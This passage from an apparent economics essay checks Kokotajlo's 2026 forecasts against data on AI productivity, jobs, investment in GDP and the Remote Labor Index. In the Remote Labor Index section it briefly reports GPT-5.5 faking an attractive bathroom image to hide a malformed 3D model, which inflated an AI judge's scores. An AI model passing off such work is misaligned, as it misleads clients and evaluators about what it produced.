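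Counting releases misses some benefits, since a release may contain more features than before. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find an audience. Still, the estimates for GitHub and for the company studied by He and colleagues both suggest that AI has sped up writing code much more than the work that follows.

Reorganising that work takes time. He and his colleagues note that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only in firms that also changed their workflows, trained their staff and let them make more decisions. Even the AI-friendly company they studied needed ten months to reach its target, and much of the adjustment was automating code review.

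### Firm surveys and pay

Managers outside software report small effects so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms said AI had not changed their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Managers may not notice a 1% effect among other changes in a business, but they would surely have noticed if AI had doubled output.

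In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

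The study's surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could take on long tasks, so they don't show what happened in 2026. The study does show how a popular technology can have almost no effect on pay. A worker who saves an hour a week may use it for other duties, and an employer has little reason to raise wages for a gain it cannot see.

### The Remote Labor Index

The studies above measure people working with AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do whole freelance projects by themselves. It used 240 projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, each with the original instructions, input files and finished work. The projects include product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, although the median cost was $200.

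Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. An almost finished project counts as a failure, even if a person could fix it in ten minutes.

| Date | Highest score | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Best agent in the first tests |
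| February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Better testing explains part of the rise. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

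Most of the increase probably came from better models. Under the improved conditions of mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored nearly twice that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AI can score well and still cost more than a human worker. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it used the whole budget every time, a 15.8% success rate would put the cost of each acceptable result at about $950, more than the average human price. A 41.3% success rate would lower that cost to about $360. Actual spending may have been well below the limit, but the client must also pay someone to check which results are acceptable.

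That checking is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older AI models. On two newer models, it estimated success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, but the human judges accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Checking can therefore be a bottleneck in design work too.

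The index also covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary information, whereas an employee often has to work out what a manager wants and find the right files. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but more through people delegating tasks to it and checking the results than through AI replacing whole jobs.

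Kokotajlo's first claim requires only that assistants work for serious economic tasks. Early results on the index gave it little support outside fields such as programming and writing. By November 2026, an agent could complete two-fifths of a varied set of paid projects to a professional's standard without help, and developers at one company were relying on AI for about 90% of their pull requests. The claim was correct for 2026 but would have been harder to defend for 2025.

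### The missing white-collar jobs

The evidence that AI has cost people jobs is weaker. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a policy group, finds that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring rather than to lay-offs.

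The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which trend one extends. The report uses growth from 2005 to 2019, which includes the deep recession of 2008 and 2009. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, instead extends growth from 2015 to 2019, when these sectors grew by a steady 1.9% a year, and finds about 3 million missing jobs. The two estimates may also cover slightly different sets of jobs. Neither estimate measures how many jobs AI has taken, since a trend can end for many reasons.

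Several explanations compete with AI or overlap with it:

- Companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this since.
- Higher interest rates have made it more expensive for them to expand.
- Some employers have cut costs because they expect AI to make staff more productive later.

Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) mentions the first and third of these, and a general streamlining of work. The third is an effect of AI but not of automation. If a manager leaves a post empty because a future model might do the work, nobody has automated the job yet, and the manager may have to fill the post if the model can't do it.

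The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in white-collar employment. The decline began in spring 2023, about a month after GPT-4 came out, when few companies could have reorganised around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that this was long before the recent advances in AI. AI could still be prolonging a slump that began for other reasons, which would fit developers' growing reliance on it during 2025 and 2026.

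Broader data show little disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale examined changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. That study ends in August 2025, but a 2026 University of Maryland analysis of 155 million US job postings also found no evidence that AI was reducing overall demand for labour.

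AI has also created some jobs. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineers and data annotators, and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. These gains may not help the people who lose their jobs, because a laid-off accountant can't easily become a data-centre electrician.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million, that would be about 0.9% of total US employment of 159 million. This would matter a great deal to the people affected, but it is consistent with Kokotajlo's remark that the job losses were "not that different from what happened many times in history".

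### Young workers

Reduced hiring mainly affects people who don't yet have a job, so any effect of AI should appear first among the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the most direct evidence, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

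The study's method addresses one rival explanation, interest rates. It compares workers more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, so a company that cut hiring across the board because of interest rates would not by itself produce the result. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work, and were absent where people mainly use it to assist with work.

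The comparison cannot rule out every other explanation. A firm that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might later have cut back on them in particular, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Software companies also faced higher borrowing costs and less generous tax treatment of research in these years, which could have made junior developers' jobs the easiest to cut.

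The Burning Glass report found a smaller effect in the same direction. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. For example, an average share of 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The Maryland researchers, by contrast, found that AI might be increasing opportunities for new graduates.

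These findings are partly compatible, because total demand for graduates can hold up while fewer of them find work in the most exposed occupations, and because job postings don't always lead to hires. But the Maryland result makes it harder to argue that AI has already damaged the prospects of young workers in general.

Slower hiring also makes Kokotajlo's second claim hard to verify. He described workers who had lost their jobs to automation, which doesn't include graduates who never get a first job, and employers don't record the posts they decide not to create. The payroll data make it fairly likely that AI has reduced employment for some young people. For older workers, the available figures don't separate lay-offs caused by AI from ordinary turnover in a very large labour market.

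## How AI investment shows up in GDP

Building a data centre counts as output during construction, even if nobody ever uses the computers inside. Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI is already affecting US GDP through this investment, while economists still debate its effect on productivity. AI can therefore raise measured growth without making workers more productive. Four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so this effect could in principle have made Kokotajlo's claim about world growth wrong.

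### The accounting

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending on finished goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose Microsoft builds a data centre in Virginia for $10 billion. It pays $3.5 billion to American builders and $6.5 billion for servers made abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6.5 billion, so GDP rises by $3.5 billion.

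Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because investment already includes the foreign servers, and GDP should count only what Americans produced. If Microsoft had bought no servers, investment and imports would both be $6.5 billion lower and GDP would be the same. *AI 투자 늘수록 무역적자 확대⋯美 경제의 역설* (정, 2026) reports a Pantheon Macroeconomics forecast that net trade would subtract 4 percentage points from US growth in the third quarter of 2026. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

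Once a data centre is running, its services can enter GDP too. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace where different sales appear:

- A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption.
- A training run on rented computers is investment, because it counts as research and development.
- A foreign company's payment for an American data centre's services is an export.
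- An American carmaker's AI subscription does not appear directly, because it is a cost of making cars, and GDP already includes the cars.

### A worked example

How much did the rise in capital spending from 2025 to 2026 add to GDP? The calculation needs five assumptions:

- Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft raise their spending from $416 billion to $730 billion, the middle of the range that Fitzgerald gives for 2026.
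- They spend 60% of it in the US. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that the US has about half of the world's data-centre capacity, and Microsoft has said that more than half of its investment would be there.
- Servers and networking take 65% of the money and buildings 35%, as at Alphabet.
- The US imports 90% of the equipment and 10% of what goes into the buildings. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, uses these shares for computers and construction.
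- Prices rise by 5%, which is only a round number.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | $416 billion | $730 billion | $314 billion |
| Spent in the US | $250 billion | $438 billion | $188 billion |
| Produced in the US | $95 billion | $166 billion | $72 billion |
| Produced in the US, at 2025 prices | $95 billion | $159 billion | $64 billion |

About four-fifths of the increase is excluded, leaving $64 billion. That is 0.19% of US GDP (roughly $33 trillion) and 0.05% of world GDP (taken here as $125 trillion).

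Most of these corrections are unnecessary for world GDP, however, because a server that the US imports counts towards another country's output, and a data centre in Ireland counts towards Ireland's. Applying only the price correction leaves a rise of $279 billion, or 0.22% of world GDP.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The 60% import share comes from Federal Reserve staff data in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026). In those data, US imports of high-tech equipment equal nearly 100% of US investment in that equipment, or about 60% after subtracting exports.

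| Assumption changed | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 0.22% |
| 80% of spending is in the US | 0.26% | 0.22% |
| Imports are 60% of equipment | 0.29% | 0.22% |
| Imports are 75% of all US spending, Furman's overall figure | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| No subtraction for imports | 0.51% | 0.22% |
| Prices rise by 20% | 0.13% | 0.15% |

The price assumption has a large effect because it applies to everything the companies bought in 2026, not only to the increase over 2025. Memory prices rose by far more than 20%, but memory is only one component of a server.

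The example leaves out Oracle, smaller cloud companies and new power plants. It also includes spending that has little to do with AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, by purchase cost, at the end of 2025.

Furman reached a similar result with a different method. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare actual data-centre investment with its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, investment was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, of which about 1 percentage point was spent on imports. GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Investment rose above trend in mid-2024, so the 0.3% is the total gain over a little more than two years.

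### Why the estimates differ so much

In September 2025, Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of that year without information-processing equipment and software, according to Fortune (2025). These categories made up 92% of growth. A few months later, Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo (2026).

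Most other estimates fall in between. Some come from central-bank economists, including Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy and Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board, whose quarterly figures appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Two more come from Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), written for the bank ING, and economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), published on Econbrowser.

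| Estimate | Period | Contribution to US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | No |
| Evercore ISI, in Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | 70% of growth | No |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | January–September 2025 | Around 20% of growth | Yes |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | 2025 | "Basically zero" | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | October–December 2025 | 0.14 percentage points | Yes |
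| Soto and colleagues | January–March 2026 | 0.73 percentage points | Yes |
| Knightley | Year to April–June 2026 | 36% of growth | Yes |
| Econbrowser | July–September 2026 | About zero | Yes |

Imports offset most of AI spending's contribution to GDP growth. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth, but net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added more than 1 point in the first quarter of 2025 before correcting for imports and about 0.3 points after.

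Technology's share of growth also depends on which categories are counted. In Knightley's broadest measure, before subtracting imports, technology accounts for 50% of growth, but that measure covers all information-processing equipment, including photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36%.

AI's share of software investment is especially hard to estimate, because companies were buying more software every year long before ChatGPT. In the US accounts, software investment is about three times as large as investment in computers, and most of it remains after subtracting imports because much of it is domestic. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent increase in software investment, whereas Furman's newer estimate leaves software out.

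Shares of growth can also mislead when growth is low. The Board economists' figure rose from 0.14 points in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, but its share of growth fell from 70% to about 35%, because the economy had grown at a rate of just 0.2% in the fourth quarter. That growth rate comes from the revised data in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Revisions have also raised average growth in the first half of 2025 from about 1.6% to about 2%, which would lower the share of a 1.5-point contribution from 94% to about 75%.

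The import correction has weaknesses of its own. The trade figures don't separate servers for data centres from laptops for households. Soto and colleagues deal with this by scaling imports down with a weight:

weight = capital-goods imports ÷ (capital-goods imports + consumer-goods imports)

If the US imports $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, the weight is 0.6. This is a rough fix, because the share of capital goods may be different for computers than for trade as a whole.

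The correction for imports may also remove some American output. Suppose a $100 server contains $45 of work done in Asia and Mexico and $55 of chip design and profit that belongs to NVIDIA. The US records $100 of investment and $100 of imports. GDP rises by $55 if the US also records NVIDIA's share as an export of services, but doesn't rise if that export is missed. Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that the official figures omit some of this income.

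Measuring GDP by what American industries produce, instead of what buyers spend, avoids subtracting imports in this way. By that method, technology industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. These industries also do much besides AI, so the figure probably overstates AI's contribution.

The 92% figure describes two categories of spending in an otherwise weak half-year. The estimates that subtract imports come closer to measuring AI's contribution to US output. They suggest that AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point a year to growth, though the amount swings widely from quarter to quarter as shipments arrive.

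### Taiwan, South Korea and other exporters

Imported equipment counts toward the GDP of the countries that make it rather than US GDP. Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of US AI-related imports, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis research cited in *AI狂潮背後的經濟警訊* (楊, 2026). These imports grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%.

AI investment has a large effect on Taiwan's GDP. US goods imports were roughly $3.4 trillion in 2025, and AI-related products made up 23% of them. If Taiwan supplied a quarter of those products throughout, its AI-related sales to the US rose by about $80 billion in two years. Perhaps half of that value came from work done in Taiwan, and the rest from foreign memory, materials and other inputs. On that assumption, sales to the US alone added around 2 percentage points a year to growth in Taiwan's economy of about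 $900 billion, before adjusting for prices.

Mexico gains less from each dollar of exports because it assembles servers from expensive chips made elsewhere. Much of the value it exports to the US comes from Taiwan, Korea or the US itself.

South Korea has benefited mainly through memory chips. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50% of world revenue from high-bandwidth memory and Samsung earned 33%. But the boom in memory revenue has come mostly from higher prices. Real GDP measures the volume of output, so selling the same chip for four times the price doesn't increase it. South Korea's income can therefore rise much faster than its real GDP.

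Taiwan and South Korea together produce just over 2% of the world's output. If both grew three percentage points faster, world growth would rise by less than 0.1 points. The 0.22% estimate for the world already includes the equipment they make for the four companies.

### Whether AI displaces other investment

AI investment adds less to GDP if it takes workers, loans or materials from other projects. At first sight, this seems to have happened in the US. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on factories fell by 22% after adjusting for construction costs, and spending on offices and warehouses each fell by 13%.

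Total US investment has hardly changed as a share of GDP. *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (di Giovanni, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares recent investment with investment in the five years before the pandemic. It averaged 21.3% of GDP in those five years and 21.5% from 2023 to early 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit* (2026).

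This pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the fall elsewhere. Factory building had boomed because of the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised semiconductor plants, and it would probably have declined anyway as that money ran out.

Interest rates are the most plausible general cause of displacement. The Federal Reserve considers the economy to be at full employment, so it responds to extra demand from AI by keeping rates higher, which discourages home building. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall to high mortgage rates and also mentions higher energy prices caused by the fighting with Iran. Those energy prices would have put upward pressure on interest rates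 even without AI.

Furman's model suggests that the displacement has been modest. The US-produced part of the above-trend investment was about 0.3% of GDP, as was the total effect on GDP. Any spending that higher interest rates discouraged must therefore have been about as large as the extra spending by people who earned money from the buildout.

AI companies have been less sensitive to interest rates than other borrowers. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) predicts that they will become more sensitive, perhaps dramatically, as they pay for more of their data centres with debt.

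Electricity seems to be a weaker channel at the national level. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2026 that power and water prices had each risen about 5% in a year. That is not far above general inflation, which reached 3.8% in October, but prices may have risen much more near large clusters of data centres.

The memory shortage is the clearest case of displacement. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that prices for memory chips and software have risen enough to raise overall US inflation. A company with a fixed equipment budget then buys fewer laptops. This reduces both US and world output, so 0.22% probably somewhat overstates the net effect on world output.

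The stock market, by contrast, has raised GDP, because people spend more when their shares rise. Furman estimates that data centres and the AI stock boom together raised US GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of data centres alone. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a Banque de France study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising share prices. The study assumes that households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. Knightley thinks 1.5 cents is more realistic, because most of the gains have gone to rich households, which spend a smaller share of their gains.

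### The claim about world growth

*What 2026 looks like* predicted that AI products would not have accelerated world growth, and investment in data centres does not contradict this. Most of the investment's effect on GDP comes from making and installing equipment, before anyone uses the finished capacity. One could argue that the investment is an indirect effect of AI products, because companies build data centres to meet demand for AI. Even then, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in 2026, and world growth often varies by more than that from year to year.

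In 2026, Kokotajlo remembered the forecast as making a stronger claim, that AI would cause no GDP growth at all. The evidence counts against that claim, because AI investment has added measurably to American output and considerably more to Taiwan's, relative to the size of each economy.

Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to that year's growth. To keep adding 0.2 points to world growth, they would have to raise their spending by more than $250 billion after inflation every year.

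## AI and productivity growth in national statistics

A lasting acceleration in growth would have to come from productivity, with people using AI to produce more from the labour and capital they already have. *What 2026 looks like* predicts that any effect of AI on GDP will be too small to detect in 2024, and that in 2026 AI products will still not have accelerated world growth.

### World growth

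The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The table also includes two averages the IMF gave in April.

| Period | World growth a year |
|---|---|
| 2000–19 | 3.7% |
| 2024–25 | About 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% |

World growth in 2026 is therefore likely to be about 0.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic average, and Kokotajlo's claim is correct.

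War has held growth down in 2026. The IMF's forecast assumes that oil costs nearly 41% more than the year before, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) also describes the war and technology as having opposite effects. The war could be hiding an acceleration caused by AI, but growth was also below the old average in 2025, before the war began. AI has helped mainly by increasing demand for equipment. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports the IMF's view that it is not yet clear whether this demand will raise productivity.

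A world total can also hide an acceleration in a few countries. In a comment on his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world GDP, because growth would presumably speed up there first. The IMF expects the US to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. It expects advanced economies as a group to grow by 2.1% in 2026, after 2.0% in 2025. South Korea should grow by 3.3%, but mainly because other countries are buying its chips.

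### US labour productivity and TFP

The US has the largest AI industry and detailed productivity statistics, so an effect should be easier to find there. The table combines two releases from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs* (November 2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (March 2026). Both cover businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour productivity growth a year | TFP growth a year |
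|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | Above 1.5% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Year to July–September 2026 | 2.1% | Not yet available |

According to the March release, TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, so it must have been above 1.5% in 2023, although the release doesn't give a figure for that year.

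US labour productivity has grown clearly faster since 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019. However, the recent growth rate of 2.2% is the same as the average since 1947.

Productivity grew fastest in 2024, the year in which Kokotajlo expected AI to have no detectable effect. He was probably still right, because growth slowed in 2025 while people were using AI much more. If AI had been the main cause of the strong growth in 2024, growth should have risen with AI use.

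The BLS splits labour productivity growth into the contributions of capital per hour worked, workers' skills and total factor productivity (TFP). In 2024, capital contributed 1.1 percentage points, skills 0.3 and TFP 1.5. In 2025, the contributions were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, so slower TFP growth accounts for most of the slowdown. AI that makes workers more efficient should show up mainly in TFP, whereas new servers add to capital.

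### How large an effect to expect

Economists often estimate the gain from a new technology with a result known as Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If an economy spends $100 on production, and $10 of that pays for tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, the same output costs $98, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 2%.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the formula to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used these inputs for the following ten years:

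- AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy.
- AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%, the average from two early experiments.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he lowered the total to about 0.53%.

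Two of his inputs now look low. The 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a custom system, whereas one general model can now do many kinds of work. The 27% saving came from studies of the original ChatGPT and of a customer-support assistant based on GPT-3. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that its Claude models cut the time users' tasks took by about 80%. The table shows the effect of raising each input in turn.

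| Inputs | Share affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| All exposed tasks | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| All exposed tasks and an 80% labour saving | 19.9% | 42.8% | 8.5% | 0.8 points |

The last row is close to an upper bound for this method, because people bring AI the tasks it is good at, and Anthropic's figure leaves out the time they later spend checking the answers. The formula is also less accurate for large savings, because once AI makes a step very cheap, that step accounts for little of the remaining cost and improving it further saves little. On the other hand, the formula ignores new products and faster scientific research, which matter most to people who expect AI to cause explosive growth.

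Other estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall within or above this range:

- The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It put the contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at only 0.01 points.
- The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, or almost 0.5 points a year.
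- Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming calculated from workers' reported time savings that AI might have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release.
- Anthropic's estimate implied 1.8 points a year of extra labour productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026 the company lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks on which Claude fails.

Two of these rely on what people believe about their own time savings or their firms' prospects, and METR's trial with programmers showed that such beliefs can be very wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

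### What the statistics could detect

US productivity growth varies so much that even a substantial effect from AI could go unnoticed for years. Between the start of 2023 and early 2026, the BLS's annualised quarterly rates ranged from –0.9% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Growth over a year is roughly the average of four such rates, so if the quarterly swings are independent, its standard deviation is half as large, or about 1 point.

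A common rule is to count an effect as detected when it is twice its standard error. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of years, which gives:

years needed = (2 × 1 point ÷ yearly effect)²

| Yearly effect | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's inputs) | About 800 |
| 0.3 points | About 45 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.8 points | About 6 |
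| 1.8 points (Anthropic's first estimate) | Just over 1 |

Even these times are optimistic, because they assume economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Average growth fell from 2.7% in 2000–07 to 1.5% in 2007–19, a bigger change than most of the effects in the table. A forecaster could attribute anything from almost none to all of the recent pickup to AI by choosing a different starting period.

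Revisions make the problem worse. In autumn 2026 the BLS cut its estimate of 2025 productivity growth at non-financial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%, but raised its estimate for all non-farm business from 2.1% to 2.3%. The preliminary annualised rate of 3.6% for July to September 2026 will probably be revised up, because the government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

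World growth figures are even less useful for detecting AI's effect. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives the US about 15% of the world economy. If AI raised US growth by one percentage point and had no effect elsewhere, world growth would rise by 0.15 points. The IMF expects world growth to fall by 0.4 points between 2025 and 2026 for other reasons.

Kokotajlo's claim about 2024 was therefore very likely to come true. It required only that nobody could find an effect in the statistics, and an effect of half a percentage point could easily have existed without anyone being able to prove it.

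### Why the effect might be small or hidden

The simplest explanation is that AI hasn't had enough time. In *The AI Moment?* (February 2026), Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that transformations take time and that AI's effect on productivity remained uncertain. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that productivity gains from technological revolutions run into frictions. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between mid-2026 and November, so productivity statistics that end in September mostly reflect weaker tools than those now available.

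A second possibility is that firms are investing in ways that statisticians don't count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year, and five of them then spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%, because the new procedures are valuable but aren't counted as output. If the procedures raise sales to $10.8 million the next year, measured productivity rises by 14%, although the firm is only 8% more productive than when it started.

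For unmeasured investment to hide half a point of productivity growth in a year, American firms would have to increase it by 0.5% of output, or roughly $125 billion. Hiding another half-point the next year would require a further increase of the same size. This could plausibly happen for a year or two, but probably not for much longer.

The J-curve theory is hard to refute because weak productivity fits its first phase and strong productivity fits its second. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added, "Maybe not" (Fortune, 2026).

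Consumers may also benefit in ways that GDP leaves out. For example, someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical bill benefits without paying. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated a benefit of $97 billion in 2024 beyond what people paid, or about 0.3% of US GDP. Tracking this benefit would require better statistics. The estimate isn't evidence against Kokotajlo's claim, which was about GDP rather than welfare.

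Finally, the gains may really be small because slower steps in the work limit output. Demirer and colleagues found this in software, where AI sped up coding much more than the release of finished programs. If so, the gains will grow over time only if firms reorganise the slow steps or AI becomes able to do them.

Lack of time seems enough to explain the figures for 2024, when AI tools were weak and few firms used them heavily. By 2026, bottlenecks probably mattered just as much, since the clearest evidence of them comes from software, where workers had adopted AI earliest and most thoroughly.

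### The case that AI is already raising US productivity

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the AI take-off was finally visible. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. New data had lowered the estimate of 2025 payroll growth by 403,000 jobs, while GDP seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter. He argued that producing so much with fewer workers was a hallmark of rising productivity. He thought the US was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

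Later figures are less favourable to his case. The BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.3% in 2025, down from 3.2% in 2024, although one would expect growth to rise at the start of a harvest. The government's revised estimate of GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 is only 0.2%. The jobs revision was also small. Removing 403,000 jobs from a total of about 159 million would raise output per worker by at most 0.25% if output stayed the same.

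Even before these revisions, The Decoder had noted that the data were noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure might explain the GDP growth.

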